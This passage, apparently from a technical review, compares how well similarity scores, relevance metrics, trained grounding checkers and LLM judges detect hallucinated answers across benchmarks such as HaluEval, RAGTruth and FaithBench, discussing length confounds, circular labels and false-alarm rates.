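| Experiment | Texts compared | What counted as suspicious | Result on HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinha | Answer and source | Low similarity or weak support | 100% false alarms when catching 95% |
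| Marín, cosine | Answer and question | Low similarity | AUROC of 0.941 |
| Marín, Semantic Grounding Index | Answer, question and source | Answer closer to the question than to the source | AUROC of about 0.81 |

A check can have a high AUROC and still have a very high false alarm rate at a particular threshold. Suppose that 94 of 100 false answers are rated more suspect than every true answer, and the other six are rated less suspect than every true answer. The AUROC is 0.94, but catching 95 of the false answers requires flagging all the true ones too.

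But the threshold doesn't explain the whole difference. In this example, the false alarms would disappear if the check had to catch only 80 false answers, but Sinha's check still had 90% false alarms at about that detection rate. Sinha's reported rates, including the estimate of 78%, imply an AUROC of at most about 0.71. This means Sinha's check ranked the answers less well regardless of the threshold, so the choice of texts and scores must also have mattered.

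The length of the answers probably mattered too. Li and colleagues' instructions allowed a false answer to have about five more words than the right one, which is a large difference when the right answer is a single word such as "Conservative". In the *Judging by the Cover* audit, the six style features alone separated HaluEval's true and false answers with an AUROC of 0.973, mostly because the false ones are longer. That is higher than the AUROC of any similarity score in the table, even though the classifier used neither the question nor the source.

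Answer length could explain many of Sinha's false alarms. A one-word answer has little in common with a whole passage, even when the passage supports it, while a longer false answer can repeat much of the passage. A longer false answer can also repeat more of the question, so it should be more similar to the question than a short true one.

In an earlier paper, *Semantic Grounding Index* (2025), Marín found that HaluEval's false answers were closer to the question than the true ones with all five embedding models he tested. This was the main reason the index worked. In his 2026 experiments, the true answers were closer in 88% to 97% of pairs. The two papers share some of the same embedding models, including all-MiniLM-L6-v2, so the choice of model can't explain the reversal.

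Developers can't safely use either result until the conflict is resolved. If the earlier paper has the direction right, a check that flags low similarity to the question would mostly flag HaluEval's true answers, and the AUROC of 0.941 would become 0.059. The known difference in length fits the earlier result better, so the 0.941 needs independent replication before anyone relies on it.

HaluEval's problems also affect HaluBench, another hallucination test set, which takes 10,000 of its 14,900 examples directly from HaluEval. MedHallu, a medical test set with deliberately false answers written by a model, has a similar weakness. Word count alone reached an AUROC of 0.710 there, compared with 0.821 for the six features.

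### Pairs that differ in one name

Researchers can avoid many style clues by changing only the fact. In *Measuring Semantic Progress in Multi-turn Dialogue via Information Gain*, He, Kasiviswanathan and Janzing (2026) did this with simple facts such as the capital of Germany. They wrote a true answer from a template, then made a false copy by replacing the correct name (Berlin, in this example) with another of the same kind. They then told GPT-5.4 to vary the wording but keep the names.

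Their score measures how much new and relevant information an answer adds to a conversation. It uses only the question and the answer, with no source document or reference answer, and a low score would count as suspicious. The software embeds each sentence of the answer and weights it by its cosine similarity to the question. For an answer of one sentence, with embeddings of length 1 and the default settings, the score is

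gain = ½ ln(1 + 4c)

where c is the cosine between question and answer, if it is above a small cut-off. A sentence with a cosine of 0.80 scores 0.718, and one with 0.78 scores 0.708. In this simple case, the score always ranks two answers in the same order as prompt-answer similarity. Longer answers can rank differently, because the score gives less credit for repeated information.

With a small embedding model, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, the true answer scored higher than the false one in about 66% of pairs at the default weighting. Giving more weight to the most relevant sentences raised this to 85–93% under several settings. The 4-billion-parameter version of the model was nearly perfect under many settings, while a model with about 2 million parameters did worse.

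The embedding model must have learned these facts in training, since the test gave it no other evidence. The result agrees with Avigad and colleagues' finding that embedding models often give the correct one of two nearly identical passages a higher score, and it is evidence against the strict view that similarity can't reflect truth at all. But it is weak evidence that the score would work as a hallucination filter, because capitals are among the best-known facts.

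The 93% figure is also the best result from a range of settings, but a developer would have to choose a setting before knowing which answers were false. He and colleagues don't recommend the score as a test of factual accuracy and warn that a confident wrong answer can score well.

### From constructed errors to natural ones

Each matched pair differs by only one name, so the result can show whether an embedding is sensitive to that fact. Constructed errors can also reveal a check's blind spots. For example, a developer could change $25 to $15 in a hundred answers and count how many the check catches. If it misses nearly all of them, it will probably miss the same kind of mistake when the chatbot makes it.

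Good results are harder to interpret because a detector may be responding to how the errors were made. *Judging by the Cover* tested this with 131 questions whose false answers had the style of TruthfulQA's true answers, which are longer, more cautious and more likely to open with a negation than its false ones. Several classifiers trained on TruthfulQA did worse than chance on these questions. One based on the language model Llama 3.2 3B was right only 27% of the time. When trained on the 476 cleaned pairs instead, it was right 45% of the time, so style explained some but not all of the failure.

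Natural errors can have recognisable features too. *Judging by the Cover* found a clear style signal in the SelfCheckGPT data, which consists of GPT-3's natural errors. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) examined answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to ordinary factual questions. Wrong answers tended to be longer, and simple measures of length often did as well as far more elaborate detectors. Length can therefore be a real clue in one system, but a length pattern from a test set is an unreliable guide to other systems, since false answers are longer than true ones in HaluEval and shorter in TruthfulQA.

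Even when errors are natural, poor labels can inflate a detector's score. Many researchers label an answer as a hallucination if it shares few words with a reference answer, which can mislabel correct answers that are long or differently worded. *The Illusion of Progress* found that labels from GPT-4o mini agreed much better with human judgement. One detector used perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns lower probability to its own words. On Mistral's answers to one set of questions, the detector's AUROC was 0.852 with the word-overlap labels but only 0.584 with GPT-4o mini's.

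A threshold chosen on constructed errors can miss most errors of other kinds. A threshold of 0.474, chosen on Sinha's swapped answers, caught about 95% of them with no false alarms. But GPT-3's natural errors in WikiBio averaged only 0.162 on the same scale, so it would have missed most of those.

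## Relevance and similarity scores compared with judged answers

Similarity scores did well in machine translation, where the output should mean the same as the input. Relevance and similarity scores do much worse when researchers compare them with verdicts on language models' answers, which should not mean the same as the questions.

### Machine translation

Translation software sometimes produces a fluent sentence that has nothing to do with the original. *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a sentence about the marvellous view from a window that was translated as "The staff were very friendly and helpful". The paper uses 3,415 German-to-English translations that professional annotators had checked. They included 323 hallucinations, meaning severe errors detached from the source sentence, and 1,044 translations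 with less serious errors. All the errors occurred naturally in the output of an ordinary translation model.

The most successful similarity score was the cosine between the embeddings of the source sentence and its translation, computed with LaBSE, a multilingual embedding model.

| Score | AUROC, all hallucinations | AUROC, fully detached translations |
|---|---|---|
| LaBSE cosine | 0.917 | 0.985 |
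| Entailment, checked in both directions | 0.909 | 0.987 |
| COMET, a quality score that uses a reference translation | 0.834 | 0.877 |
| The translation model's own confidence | 0.830 | 0.935 |
| LASER cosine | 0.794 | 0.912 |

LaBSE detected hallucinations better than the model's own confidence, which had been the best detector until then. It also outperformed COMET, without needing a reference translation. LASER, another multilingual embedding model, did worse than the confidence score. Dale and colleagues attribute the difference between LaBSE and LASER to training, because LaBSE's developers had trained it to rank translations.

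LaBSE still raised many false alarms. At a threshold that caught 90% of the hallucinations, only 26% of the translations it flagged were hallucinations, so it must also have flagged about 27% of the translations without them. It also missed most of the less serious errors, and would probably have passed a translation that changed a fee from $25 to $15.

Low similarity between a translation and its original suggests an error, because a good translation adds nothing. But a good answer has to add a fact that the question leaves out. The translation result therefore gives more support for comparing an answer with its source, which should contain that fact, than with the question. Even then, it mainly supports using similarity to find answers that have little to do with the source.

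### Ragas answer relevance and human ratings

Ragas answer relevance avoids the mismatch by generating questions from the answer. Es and colleagues validated it on 50 Wikipedia pages about events since the start of 2022. ChatGPT wrote a question about each page and answered it from the page's introduction. It then answered again, with the instruction to do so "in an incomplete manner". Two annotators chose the more relevant answer in each pair. They agreed about 90% of the time and settled disagreements by discussion.

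Ragas gave the higher score to the annotators' choice in 39 of the 50 pairs (78%). With so few pairs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 65% to 87%. Guessing would be right half the time. Ragas did better than ChatGPT, which matched the annotators in 52% of pairs when it rated each answer from 0 to 10 and in 40% when it picked the better answer directly. Es and colleagues say that the differences between the paired answers were often very subtle.

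This test measures whether the score detects incomplete answers. It does not measure whether the score detects false ones, because nobody recorded which answers were false. Some of the incomplete answers may well have been false, because their prompt included no source passage and the events happened after the model's reported training cutoff.

The telecom study by Roychowdhury and colleagues comes closer to testing whether answers are true. Their system answered each question from a single retrieved passage, which was sometimes the wrong one. They used a language model to compare these answers with ones prepared by experts, counting matching and conflicting statements. The table gives the average scores with the right and the wrong passage.

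| Embedding model | Answer relevance: right / wrong passage | Factual correctness: right / wrong passage |
|---|---|---|
| llm-embedder | 0.90 / 0.88 | 0.77 / 0.22 |
| text-embedding-ada-002 | 0.88 / 0.83 | 0.78 / 0.26 |
| bge-large | 0.78 / 0.74 | 0.77 / 0.24 |
| bge-large, further trained on telecom text | 0.55 / 0.50 | 0.76 / 0.26 |
| The same, with a fine-tuned Mistral model | 0.36 / 0.36 | 0.82 / 0.38 |

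With the wrong passage, factual correctness fell by more than half, while answer relevance fell by at most 0.05. If the relevance scores for right-passage and wrong-passage answers each roughly follow a bell curve, their averages and spreads imply an AUROC between 0.5 and 0.7 for telling the two groups apart. The choice of models affected the relevance score far more than the choice of passage did.

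Roychowdhury and colleagues call the score "not very interpretable", mainly because it treats cosine similarity as an absolute measure. They also found that some of the generated questions were trivial paraphrases or wrong. Their detailed comparison with experts' judgments of the answers covers only faithfulness and factual correctness, which they considered more reliable.

Relevance scores can also be low for answers that people consider fully relevant. In *ragR*, Rehman, Lu and colleagues (2026) built a version of the Ragas scores for the programming language R and tested it on an anatomy textbook, a policy brief about social media in education and *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. They wrote 30 questions for each document, and GPT-4o mini answered them. Two annotators rated the relevance of every answer as 0, 0.5 or 1 and were told to ignore whether it was true. To compare the automatic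 scores with these ratings, Rehman and colleagues rounded each score to the nearest of the same three values.

Both annotators gave full marks to all 60 answers about the textbook and the policy brief. The automatic score was below full marks for three of the textbook answers and six of the policy answers. The reported averages imply that one of the policy answers scored 0. A relevant answer would rarely have a cosine low enough to round to 0, so the software may have misclassified this one as evasive. Rehman and colleagues confirm that their score gives 0 to replies such as "I don't know", which is partly why they left out questions that the documents could not answer.

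For *Alice*, the annotators gave a few answers less than full marks, but the software marked down different answers. Agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was −0.07, where 0 is the level expected by chance.

The score matched the annotators' ratings for 80% to 90% of the answers, which Rehman and colleagues describe as strong overall agreement. But a program that gave every answer full marks would have matched the ratings more often on all three documents. Because so few answers were irrelevant, the experiment can show that the score raises false alarms, but not how well it detects irrelevance.

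An LLM judge that grades relevance directly may follow human ratings more closely than a similarity score does. *RAGXplain* (2025) compared a judge's grades with human grades for 100 answers, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average difference was about 0.36 points, and the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.65. The annotators used the judge's prompts as their grading instructions, which may have increased the agreement.

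These human ratings of relevance don't measure whether an answer is right. *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (2026) found that scores computed without a reference answer correlated only weakly with average human ratings of answers as a whole, and described this as unsurprising.

### Similarity to a reference answer

Similarity scores should be much more likely to detect errors when they compare an answer with a reference answer instead of the question. Developers normally lack reference answers, but researchers can use them to test how well similarity works under favourable conditions.

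*The Illusion of Progress* tested several scores in this way on answers that Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B gave to three sets of factual questions. GPT-4o mini labeled the answers.

| Score, comparing answer and reference | AUROC, Llama | AUROC, Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 0.878 | 0.825 |
| BERTScore | 0.769 | 0.730 |
| BLEU | 0.624 | 0.682 |

ROUGE here measures the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order. It did better than BERTScore, although BERTScore can recognise words with similar meanings. All three scores gave some indication of whether an answer was correct, but none was close to reliable, even with the right answer to compare against.

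Similarity scores can fail in more ways when answers are longer. Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, asked 36 language models what they knew about 4,685 people, software tools and other named subjects. Their measure, NameRank, is the share of models that recognise a subject. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, judged the responses and counted a subject as recognised only if the response stated a specific, correct fact that the answering model could not have guessed or taken from the question.

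Li and Shi also computed the cosine similarity between each response and a reference text of 100 to 200 words. Excluding refusals, it averaged 0.88 for the 84,518 responses that showed recognition and 0.80 for the 43,831 that did not. The two groups overlapped so heavily that no threshold could separate them. In the most extreme cases, models had confidently invented biographies for little-known researchers with common names. An invented biography of a computer scientist still describes computer science, so its embedding lies close to that of the real one. However, a response could fail the recognition test without being false, because it could simply be vague or generic.

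Similarity did even worse in *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026). The test used 5,000 answers by Llama 2 7B to questions about short passages, some of which did not contain the answer. Mistral 7B provided the main labels by judging whether the passage supported each answer. Cosine similarity had an AUROC of 0.411, and a score based on shared words had 0.422. Both scores apparently compared the answer with the dataset's reference answers, although this isn't explicit in the paper.

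Reversing the cosine score would give an AUROC of 0.59, so the score contained little information in either direction. The unanswerable questions may be partly responsible, because they have no reference answer to compare with a correct refusal. A classifier using Llama's internal activations reached 0.858 on the same answers, but Salehmohamed and colleagues had trained it on Mistral's verdicts, while the similarity scores were not trained for the task.

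*Response drift across frontier large language models* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026) compared automatic similarity scores with human ratings. Each of 47 participants rated how faithfully ten models' answers to 62 questions matched answers that experts had validated. The similarity scores explained less than 2% of the variation in the ratings, and higher scores tended weakly to go with lower ratings. The ratings measure closeness to one particular answer, and a correct answer can differ from it. But similarity scores are supposed to capture that closeness, which makes the result more damaging.

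*The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation* (2025) compared BLEU, BERTScore and similar scores with rankings based on people's choices between pairs of answers. The correlations were low for every score and every aspect of quality.

In contrast to these results, a simple similarity score appeared to work well on constructed errors. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) measured the cosine similarity between the word counts of answers and reference answers, giving rare words more weight. The score reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval but fell to about 0.50 on two datasets that the paper classes as freely generated.

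The figure for HaluEval is probably high because each good answer is the reference answer itself and matches perfectly, while the false answer paired with it has different words. Of the two other datasets, HaluBench takes most of its examples from HaluEval, so calling it freely generated is questionable. RAGTruth does consist of natural answers with human labels, and the score did no better than chance on it.

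### When similarity supplies the labels

Some researchers use similarity to define which answers count as hallucinations. In *BEACON*, Bera, Ali and colleagues (2026) collected 7,617 answers by Mistral 7B to questions from seven datasets. They labelled an answer correct if its cosine similarity to any reference answer was above 0.85, and a hallucination otherwise. By this rule, 61% of the answers were hallucinations.

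The rule can mislabel answers in both directions. Suppose the reference is "An overseas transfer costs $25." The cosines below are invented.

| Answer | Cosine | Label | In fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| An overseas transfer costs $15. | 0.95 | Correct | False |
| You'll pay twenty-five dollars to send money abroad. | 0.76 | Hallucination | True |

A researcher who then tested similarity to the reference as a hallucination detector, using the same embedding model, would get a perfect AUROC of 1 even if every label were wrong, because the labels were derived from the same score.

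Bera and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.81 for a different detector, which combines 31 measures, many of them based on how much a model's answers to the same question vary. The detector doesn't use the reference answer, but the test may still be partly circular, because the detector was trained on the similarity-based labels and several of its measures are also cosines between embeddings. Part of the 0.81 could therefore come from detecting answers that resemble a short reference, for example in length, rather than answers that are true.

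They acknowledge that similarity can miss subtle factual errors and mislabel answers to questions with more than one correct answer. They also say their labelling method is consistent with SelfCheckGPT and HaluEval. That comparison is misleading, because human annotators labelled SelfCheckGPT's data and HaluEval's false answers were deliberately created to be false.

*BEACON* gets its labels from similarity to reference answers. The same nine people wrote the study in which this similarity did worse than chance at predicting a language model's verdicts, with an AUROC of 0.41. The two papers use different questions and labelling methods, but the contrast is a good reason to have people check a sample of *BEACON*'s labels.

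*The Illusion of Progress* checked labels based on ROUGE against human judgements. Under a common rule, an answer counts as a hallucination if its ROUGE score against the reference is below 0.3. Three annotators judged 200 of Mistral's answers, chosen to include many on which ROUGE and GPT-4o mini disagreed. They found that only 40% of the answers labelled as hallucinations by ROUGE were wrong, compared with 74% of those labelled by GPT-4o mini. Each method caught 96% of the wrong answers. Because the sample concentrated on disputed cases, ROUGE labels are probably more accurate on ordinary answers.

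Replacing ROUGE labels with labels from GPT-4o mini changed how well several hallucination detectors appeared to work. The table gives each detector's average AUROC over the three question sets, with the ROUGE figure first.

| Detector | Llama's answers | Mistral's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenscore (variation in the model's internal states) | 0.763 → 0.686 | 0.817 → 0.656 |
| Perplexity | 0.715 → 0.725 | 0.737 → 0.570 |
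| Semantic entropy (variation in meaning between answers) | 0.751 → 0.760 | 0.782 → 0.712 |

All three detectors lost accuracy on Mistral's answers, while two of them gained slightly on Llama's. The paper's headline figure is a 45.9% drop for perplexity on one question set, but the paper divides the loss by the new, lower score. As a share of the original score, the loss is 31%.

Answer length explains much of the problem. Answers of more than 100 tokens always fell below the ROUGE threshold, whether or not they were correct, so a detector that responded to length could appear to detect errors. Eigenscore's correlation with length was above 0.8 for both models. In another experiment, the researchers repeated sentences in Mistral's answers without adding new content, which raised the measured AUROC on one question set from 0.852 to 0.964.

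### Finding off-topic answers

These results support using relevance scores only for the narrower task of finding answers that miss the question. Sinha's swapped answers, for example, were easy to detect by comparing them with the source. *Adapting Standard Retrieval Benchmarks to Evaluate Generated Answers* (2024) also found that generated answers were, on average, more similar to passages with higher relevance ratings. However, it notes that GPT-4 can write convincing but incorrect answers when prompted to.

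Research on automated speaking tests measures this use directly, though the answers come from people instead of language models. The software checks whether a candidate's reply addresses a question such as "What kind of flowers do you like?" *Gated Convolutional Bidirectional Attention-based Model for Off-topic Spoken Response Detection* (2020) compared methods set to reject only 0.1% of on-topic replies. Its model did better than earlier ones, including on questions that were not in its training data. But the model had learned the task from examples, so the result doesn't show that a simple cosine threshold would work.

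*PersonaDrift* (2025) tested detectors meant to flag off-topic replies from people with dementia. The detectors used similarity to the prompt and three other features. The conversations were simulated, and the researchers inserted the off-topic replies themselves. These replies were harder to detect than emotionally flat ones, because people often drift away from a subject gradually.

*A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (2024) also uses a plain cosine threshold as a baseline, but to catch requests that the application isn't meant to handle. The baseline compares the user's prompt with the developer's instructions, so a prompt could pass and still get an irrelevant answer.

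The value of a relevance check also depends on how often a chatbot goes off topic. In the tests by Rehman and colleagues, the annotators found no irrelevant answers among the 60 about the textbook and the policy brief, but the score marked down nine of them (15%). If 10 of a bank chatbot's 1,000 answers were off topic, and the score caught all 10 but also marked down 15% of the rest, staff would have to review about 159 answers to find those 10. A lower threshold would reduce false alarms but might also miss some off-topic answers.

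## Grounding checks compared with human annotation

The most direct way to test a grounding check is to compare its verdicts with those of people who have read both the source and the answer. Several research groups have collected human verdicts, mostly on errors that language models made in ordinary use. These groups normally count a statement as a hallucination if the source doesn't support it, even if it is true. LLM judges and the best of the trained checkers tend to agree with the annotators most, but they still make many mistakes, and the annotators sometimes disagree with each other.

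### How people labelled the answers

RAGTruth, the collection used to train LettuceDetect, contains answers by six language models, which summarised articles, answered questions from retrieved passages and wrote overviews of businesses from Yelp data. Annotators highlighted unsupported words and recorded whether each highlighted passage contradicted the source or just added to it. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) reports that 35% of the 2,700 test answers have at least one highlighted passage.

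FaithBench is smaller and deliberately difficult. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, describe how its creators chose 75 articles on which automatic detectors had often disagreed. Ten language models summarised each article, and annotators gave any hallucination they found one of three labels:

- **unwanted**, if the summary contradicted the article or added unsupported information;
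- **benign**, if the information was missing from the article but supported by general knowledge;
- **questionable**, if the case was unclear.

The benign label separates whether the source supports a claim from whether the claim is true, which most grounding datasets don't do. In Vectara's example about *Boyhood*, naming Richard Linklater as the director would be benign because he did direct the film, while crediting Vanessa Taylor as co-writer would be unwanted.

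MiniCheck's developers assembled LLM-AggreFact from existing datasets in which people had judged whether documents supported particular claims. They used its 13,000 test claims to compare the cost of their model with that of GPT-4. They reduced the various labels to two, supported and unsupported, so information added to what the document says counts as unsupported whether it is true or false. LLM-AggreFact is easy to confuse with AggreFact, an older collection of summaries by models that predate ChatGPT.

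Disagreement between annotators limits how well any of these datasets can measure a check's accuracy. If one label in ten were wrong, a perfect check would match only 90% of the labels. Tamber and colleagues report that FaithBench's annotators agreed imperfectly overall and poorly on benign and questionable cases. They also found that some labels were wrong. A check that scores a few points higher than another on FaithBench may therefore not be more accurate.

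### Metrics that flag almost everything

A score can also look good because most of the answers in a test set are bad. Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, found this when they compared six metrics with existing labels. Three of their five test sets come from Begin, in which people labelled dialogue replies from older models, including GPT-2 and T5, as faithful or unfaithful to a source. The other two come from HaluEval, for which ChatGPT was instructed to write the false answers.

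In the main comparison by Kulkarni and colleagues, an LLM judge averaged 0.74, BERTScore between answer and source 0.65, and a model trained to judge consistency 0.50. These averages are not directly comparable, because the judge's score is a weighted F1 and the other two summarise performance across all thresholds. The researchers call the judge GPT-4, but it was the smaller GPT-4o mini.

An appendix gives weighted F1 for all six metrics. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged answers that are bad, with the detection rate. The weighted version calculates F1 separately for bad and good answers and averages the two in proportion to their numbers. If a share s of the answers is bad, a program that flags every answer gets

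weighted F1 = 2s² / (1 + s)

About 83% of the replies in the first Begin set are unfaithful, so labeling every reply unfaithful scores 0.75 on that set. The table compares the six metrics with this baseline.

| Metric | Begin: CMU | Begin: TopicalChat | Begin: Wizard of Wikipedia | Average with HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge (GPT-4o mini) | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Combination of the other five | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
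| Critic, an entailment model trained on dialogue | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| BERTScore between answer and source | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Q², which generates and answers questions | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| Consistency model | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| *Flagging every answer* | *0.75* | *0.74* | *0.47* | |

BERTScore flagged nearly every reply in all three Begin sets, including 3,804 of 3,805 in TopicalChat, so it did no better than flagging everything. The consistency model did the same, as did the combined metric on two of the sets, although Kulkarni and colleagues recommend the combined metric as a good choice. They had chosen the threshold that gave each continuous score its highest weighted F1, and for these scores that threshold flagged nearly every reply.

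The LLM judge's lead also depends on HaluEval. On the three human-labelled Begin sets alone, the judge averaged 0.77 and Critic 0.78, and on TopicalChat the judge did slightly worse than flagging everything. Critic did poorly on HaluEval, which suggests that its training on dialogue didn't generalise to other material. Q² scored 0.87 on HaluEval's question answering, the best result there, but between 0.40 and 0.51 on Begin.

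Most pairs of metrics agreed only weakly, and on Begin the consistency model's scores tended to be lower when the LLM judge's were higher. A developer who replaced one metric with another could therefore end up flagging quite different answers, even if the two metrics had similar average scores.

### Several kinds of check on the same answers

Scores from different test sets are hard to compare, but some researchers have run several kinds of check on the same answers. Trautmann, Ostapuk and colleagues (2024) at Thomson Reuters ran the widest range of checks in *Measuring the Groundedness of Legal Question-Answering Systems*. They started with GPT-4 answers that legal professionals had verified as grounded, then told GPT-4o to introduce subtle errors. One error changed the point at which the duty to preserve evidence ends, from when a party no longer reasonably anticipates litigation to when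 the party files a motion to dismiss.

The table gives each method's accuracy on 316 test answers. Guessing would get about half of them right. The researchers measured the times on a separate development set.

| Method | Accuracy | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity between answer and source sentences | 49.7% | 1.2 |
| Vectara's HHEM, second version | 56.3% | 4.6 |
| Vectara's HHEM, first version | 59.5% | 3.0 |
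| Classifier trained on the legal data | 62.0% | 6.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge | 71.5% | 5.2 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 76.3% | 2.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, extracting and comparing claims | 77.5% | 26.1 |

Cosine similarity was useless here, which fits its weakness on sentences that copy the source except for one detail. The researchers used embeddings from Legal-BERT, a language model trained on legal text. An embedding model trained to compare sentences might have done somewhat better. GPT-4o may have had an advantage because it had written the errors, but the method that used Claude to compare claims did about as well. That method's F1 was 0.77 on the test set, and its headline F1 of 0.80 comes from the development set.

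These errors were constructed, so the ranking still needs to be checked on natural errors. Tamber and colleagues compared trained checkers with LLM judges on four sets of human-labelled summaries. They used balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of good summaries that pass. A check that flags everything therefore scores 50%, however many of the summaries are bad. In the results below, each check processed a whole summary at once.

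| Check | AggreFact | RAGTruth | TofuEval (meetings) | FaithBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 76.6% | 64.4% | 69.4% | 52.6% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck, 7 billion parameters | 79.9% | 79.4% | 78.8% | 55.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B as judge | 55.5% | 62.9% | 55.3% | 60.9% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 81.6% | 82.6% | 76.3% | 65.9% |
| o3-mini as judge | 82.1% | 79.8% | 69.2% | 68.8% |

GPT-4o had the highest average score. Bespoke-MiniCheck scored slightly lower than GPT-4o on AggreFact and RAGTruth, higher on the meeting summaries, and about ten points lower on FaithBench. The small Llama model scored below both on every set except FaithBench, so an LLM judge is not always better than a trained checker. The judge's prompt also affects the results. A different prompt raised GPT-4o's score on the meeting summaries from 76.3% to 81.6%.

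Most of the authors worked at Vectara, which developed HHEM, and this makes HHEM's weak results more credible. It reached only 64.4% on RAGTruth's summaries, even though Vectara had trained it partly on RAGTruth's training set. Its 52.6% on FaithBench is barely better than chance. That figure may be unfairly low, because disagreements between HHEM and other detectors determined which articles went into FaithBench. However, Tamber and colleagues made the test easier for every check by leaving out the benign and questionable summaries.

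Splitting summaries into claims raised HHEM's score on FaithBench from 52.6% to 66.7% but lowered Bespoke-MiniCheck's score on RAGTruth from 79.4% to 73.3%. A developer would therefore have to test the chosen checker with and without splitting.

A detector trained for one dataset can do well on that dataset. Mulakkayala and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on RAGTruth. On the test set, it caught 78.5% of the answers with hallucinations and wrongly flagged 10% of those without. Sinha's combination of embeddings, entailment and word overlap wrongly flagged 88% of the RAGTruth answers without hallucinations, although it was set to catch more of those with them. The trained detector's result comes from the best of five training runs, one of which failed completely, and is weak evidence of how well it would handle a bank's documents.

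### Testing support without a trained checker

A grounding check can also measure how much a sentence depends on the source. Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, uses an ordinary language model to calculate how probable each word of a finished answer is, first with the source and then without it. If the source supports a sentence, its words should usually become more probable when the model can read the source. For a sentence of n tokens, the score is

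gap = (1/n) × Σ [ln p(token, with source) − ln p(token, without source)]

A low gap marks a sentence as suspect. Suppose the model gives "$25" a probability of 0.90 after reading the bank's fee schedule and 0.05 without it. That token adds ln(0.90/0.05), or 2.9, to the sum. If the answer has "$15" instead, reading the schedule might lower the token's probability from 0.05 to 0.01, contributing −1.6. But the rest of the sentence copies the schedule, so reading it would make those words more probable, and the average might still be high enough for the check to miss the wrong fee.

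Bouke compared this method with other checks on the same sentences from three datasets. RAGTruth is the only one in which people marked the exact unsupported words. The table gives the AUROC for finding unsupported sentences.

| Method | RAGTruth | TofuEval | RAGBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 0.745 | 0.700 | 0.603 |
| Entailment model, best version | 0.721 | 0.727 | 0.636 |
| AlignScore, a trained checker | 0.791 | 0.783 | 0.650 |
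| MiniCheck | 0.831 | 0.788 | 0.647 |
| LLM judge, 14 billion parameters | 0.853 | 0.881 | 0.714 |

The judge was the most accurate on all three, and MiniCheck came close on RAGTruth. The gap method performed about as well as the entailment model and needed no labelled training data. Sentence length had an AUROC of only 0.548 on RAGTruth, so these results don't depend on the length differences that made HaluEval's false answers easy to spot.

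The main advantage of the gap method is that it needs little computation. With a small 1.5-billion-parameter model, it used about one forty-seventh as much computation as the judge and still reached 0.717 on RAGTruth. But MiniCheck was far more accurate and used only about 1.7 times as much computation as that version of the gap method. For most developers, MiniCheck would be the better choice, unless its training doesn't suit their language or subject.

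Every method did worst on RAGBench. For the gap method, one likely reason is that a model can often answer short factual questions from memory. A sentence about the capital of Japan is highly probable with or without the source, so a supported answer can look unsupported. This should happen less often with little-known facts, such as a bank's fees.

For a whole answer, the lowest sentence gap predicted hallucination better than the average gap, with an AUROC of 0.814 compared with 0.736 on RAGTruth. This is evidence for the strict rule in RT4CHART, which flags an answer if even one claim fails, and against averaging the score of a sentence that gives a wrong fee with the scores of several correct sentences.

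Bouke's software can also show a reviewer where a sentence's support seems to come from. It removes one passage of the source at a time and returns the one whose removal lowers the sentence's probability most. Three annotators examined 120 supported sentences and judged that the returned passage supported the sentence at least partly for 82.5% of them. The annotators agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.94 out of a maximum of 1.

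### Giving the judge annotated examples

Vectara developed FaithJudge to address HHEM's weaknesses. It is an LLM judge that uses human labels of other answers based on the same source. To assess a FaithBench summary, it receives the other nine summaries of that article, with the annotators' highlights and labels. These examples show which parts of the article other models got wrong and how strict the annotators were.

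With o3-mini as the judge, balanced accuracy on FaithBench was 84.0% with examples and 68.8% without them. The table shows how often FaithJudge flagged summaries with each human label.

| Annotators' label | Summaries | Flagged by FaithJudge |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | 396 | 322 (81%) |
| Questionable | 67 | 38 (57%) |
| Benign | 84 | 34 (40%) |
| No hallucination | 203 | 27 (13%) |

FaithJudge flagged 81% of the unwanted summaries and passed 87% of the clean ones, which gives the average of 84.0%. That average leaves out the two categories in between, where a correct verdict is harder to define. FaithJudge passed most of the benign summaries, although they contain information that the article doesn't support.

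FaithJudge's reliance on annotated examples also limits where developers can use it. Researchers can annotate answers based on a benchmark's sources once, then use FaithJudge to test new models on the same sources. A chatbot that retrieves different passages for every question would rarely have annotated answers based on those passages.

Vectara built FaithJudge mainly for its public leaderboards, which rank models by how often they hallucinate. The original leaderboard uses HHEM and covers more than 130 models. Ten of these are also in FaithBench, which gives 45 pairs of models to compare. The HHEM leaderboard ordered 16 of the pairs differently from the human annotations, and FaithJudge ordered 6 differently. Some of HHEM's disagreements may be due to the leaderboard's larger set of articles. Even so, a small difference between two models on that leaderboard is weak evidence that one hallucinates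 less.

### How closely LLM judges agree with people

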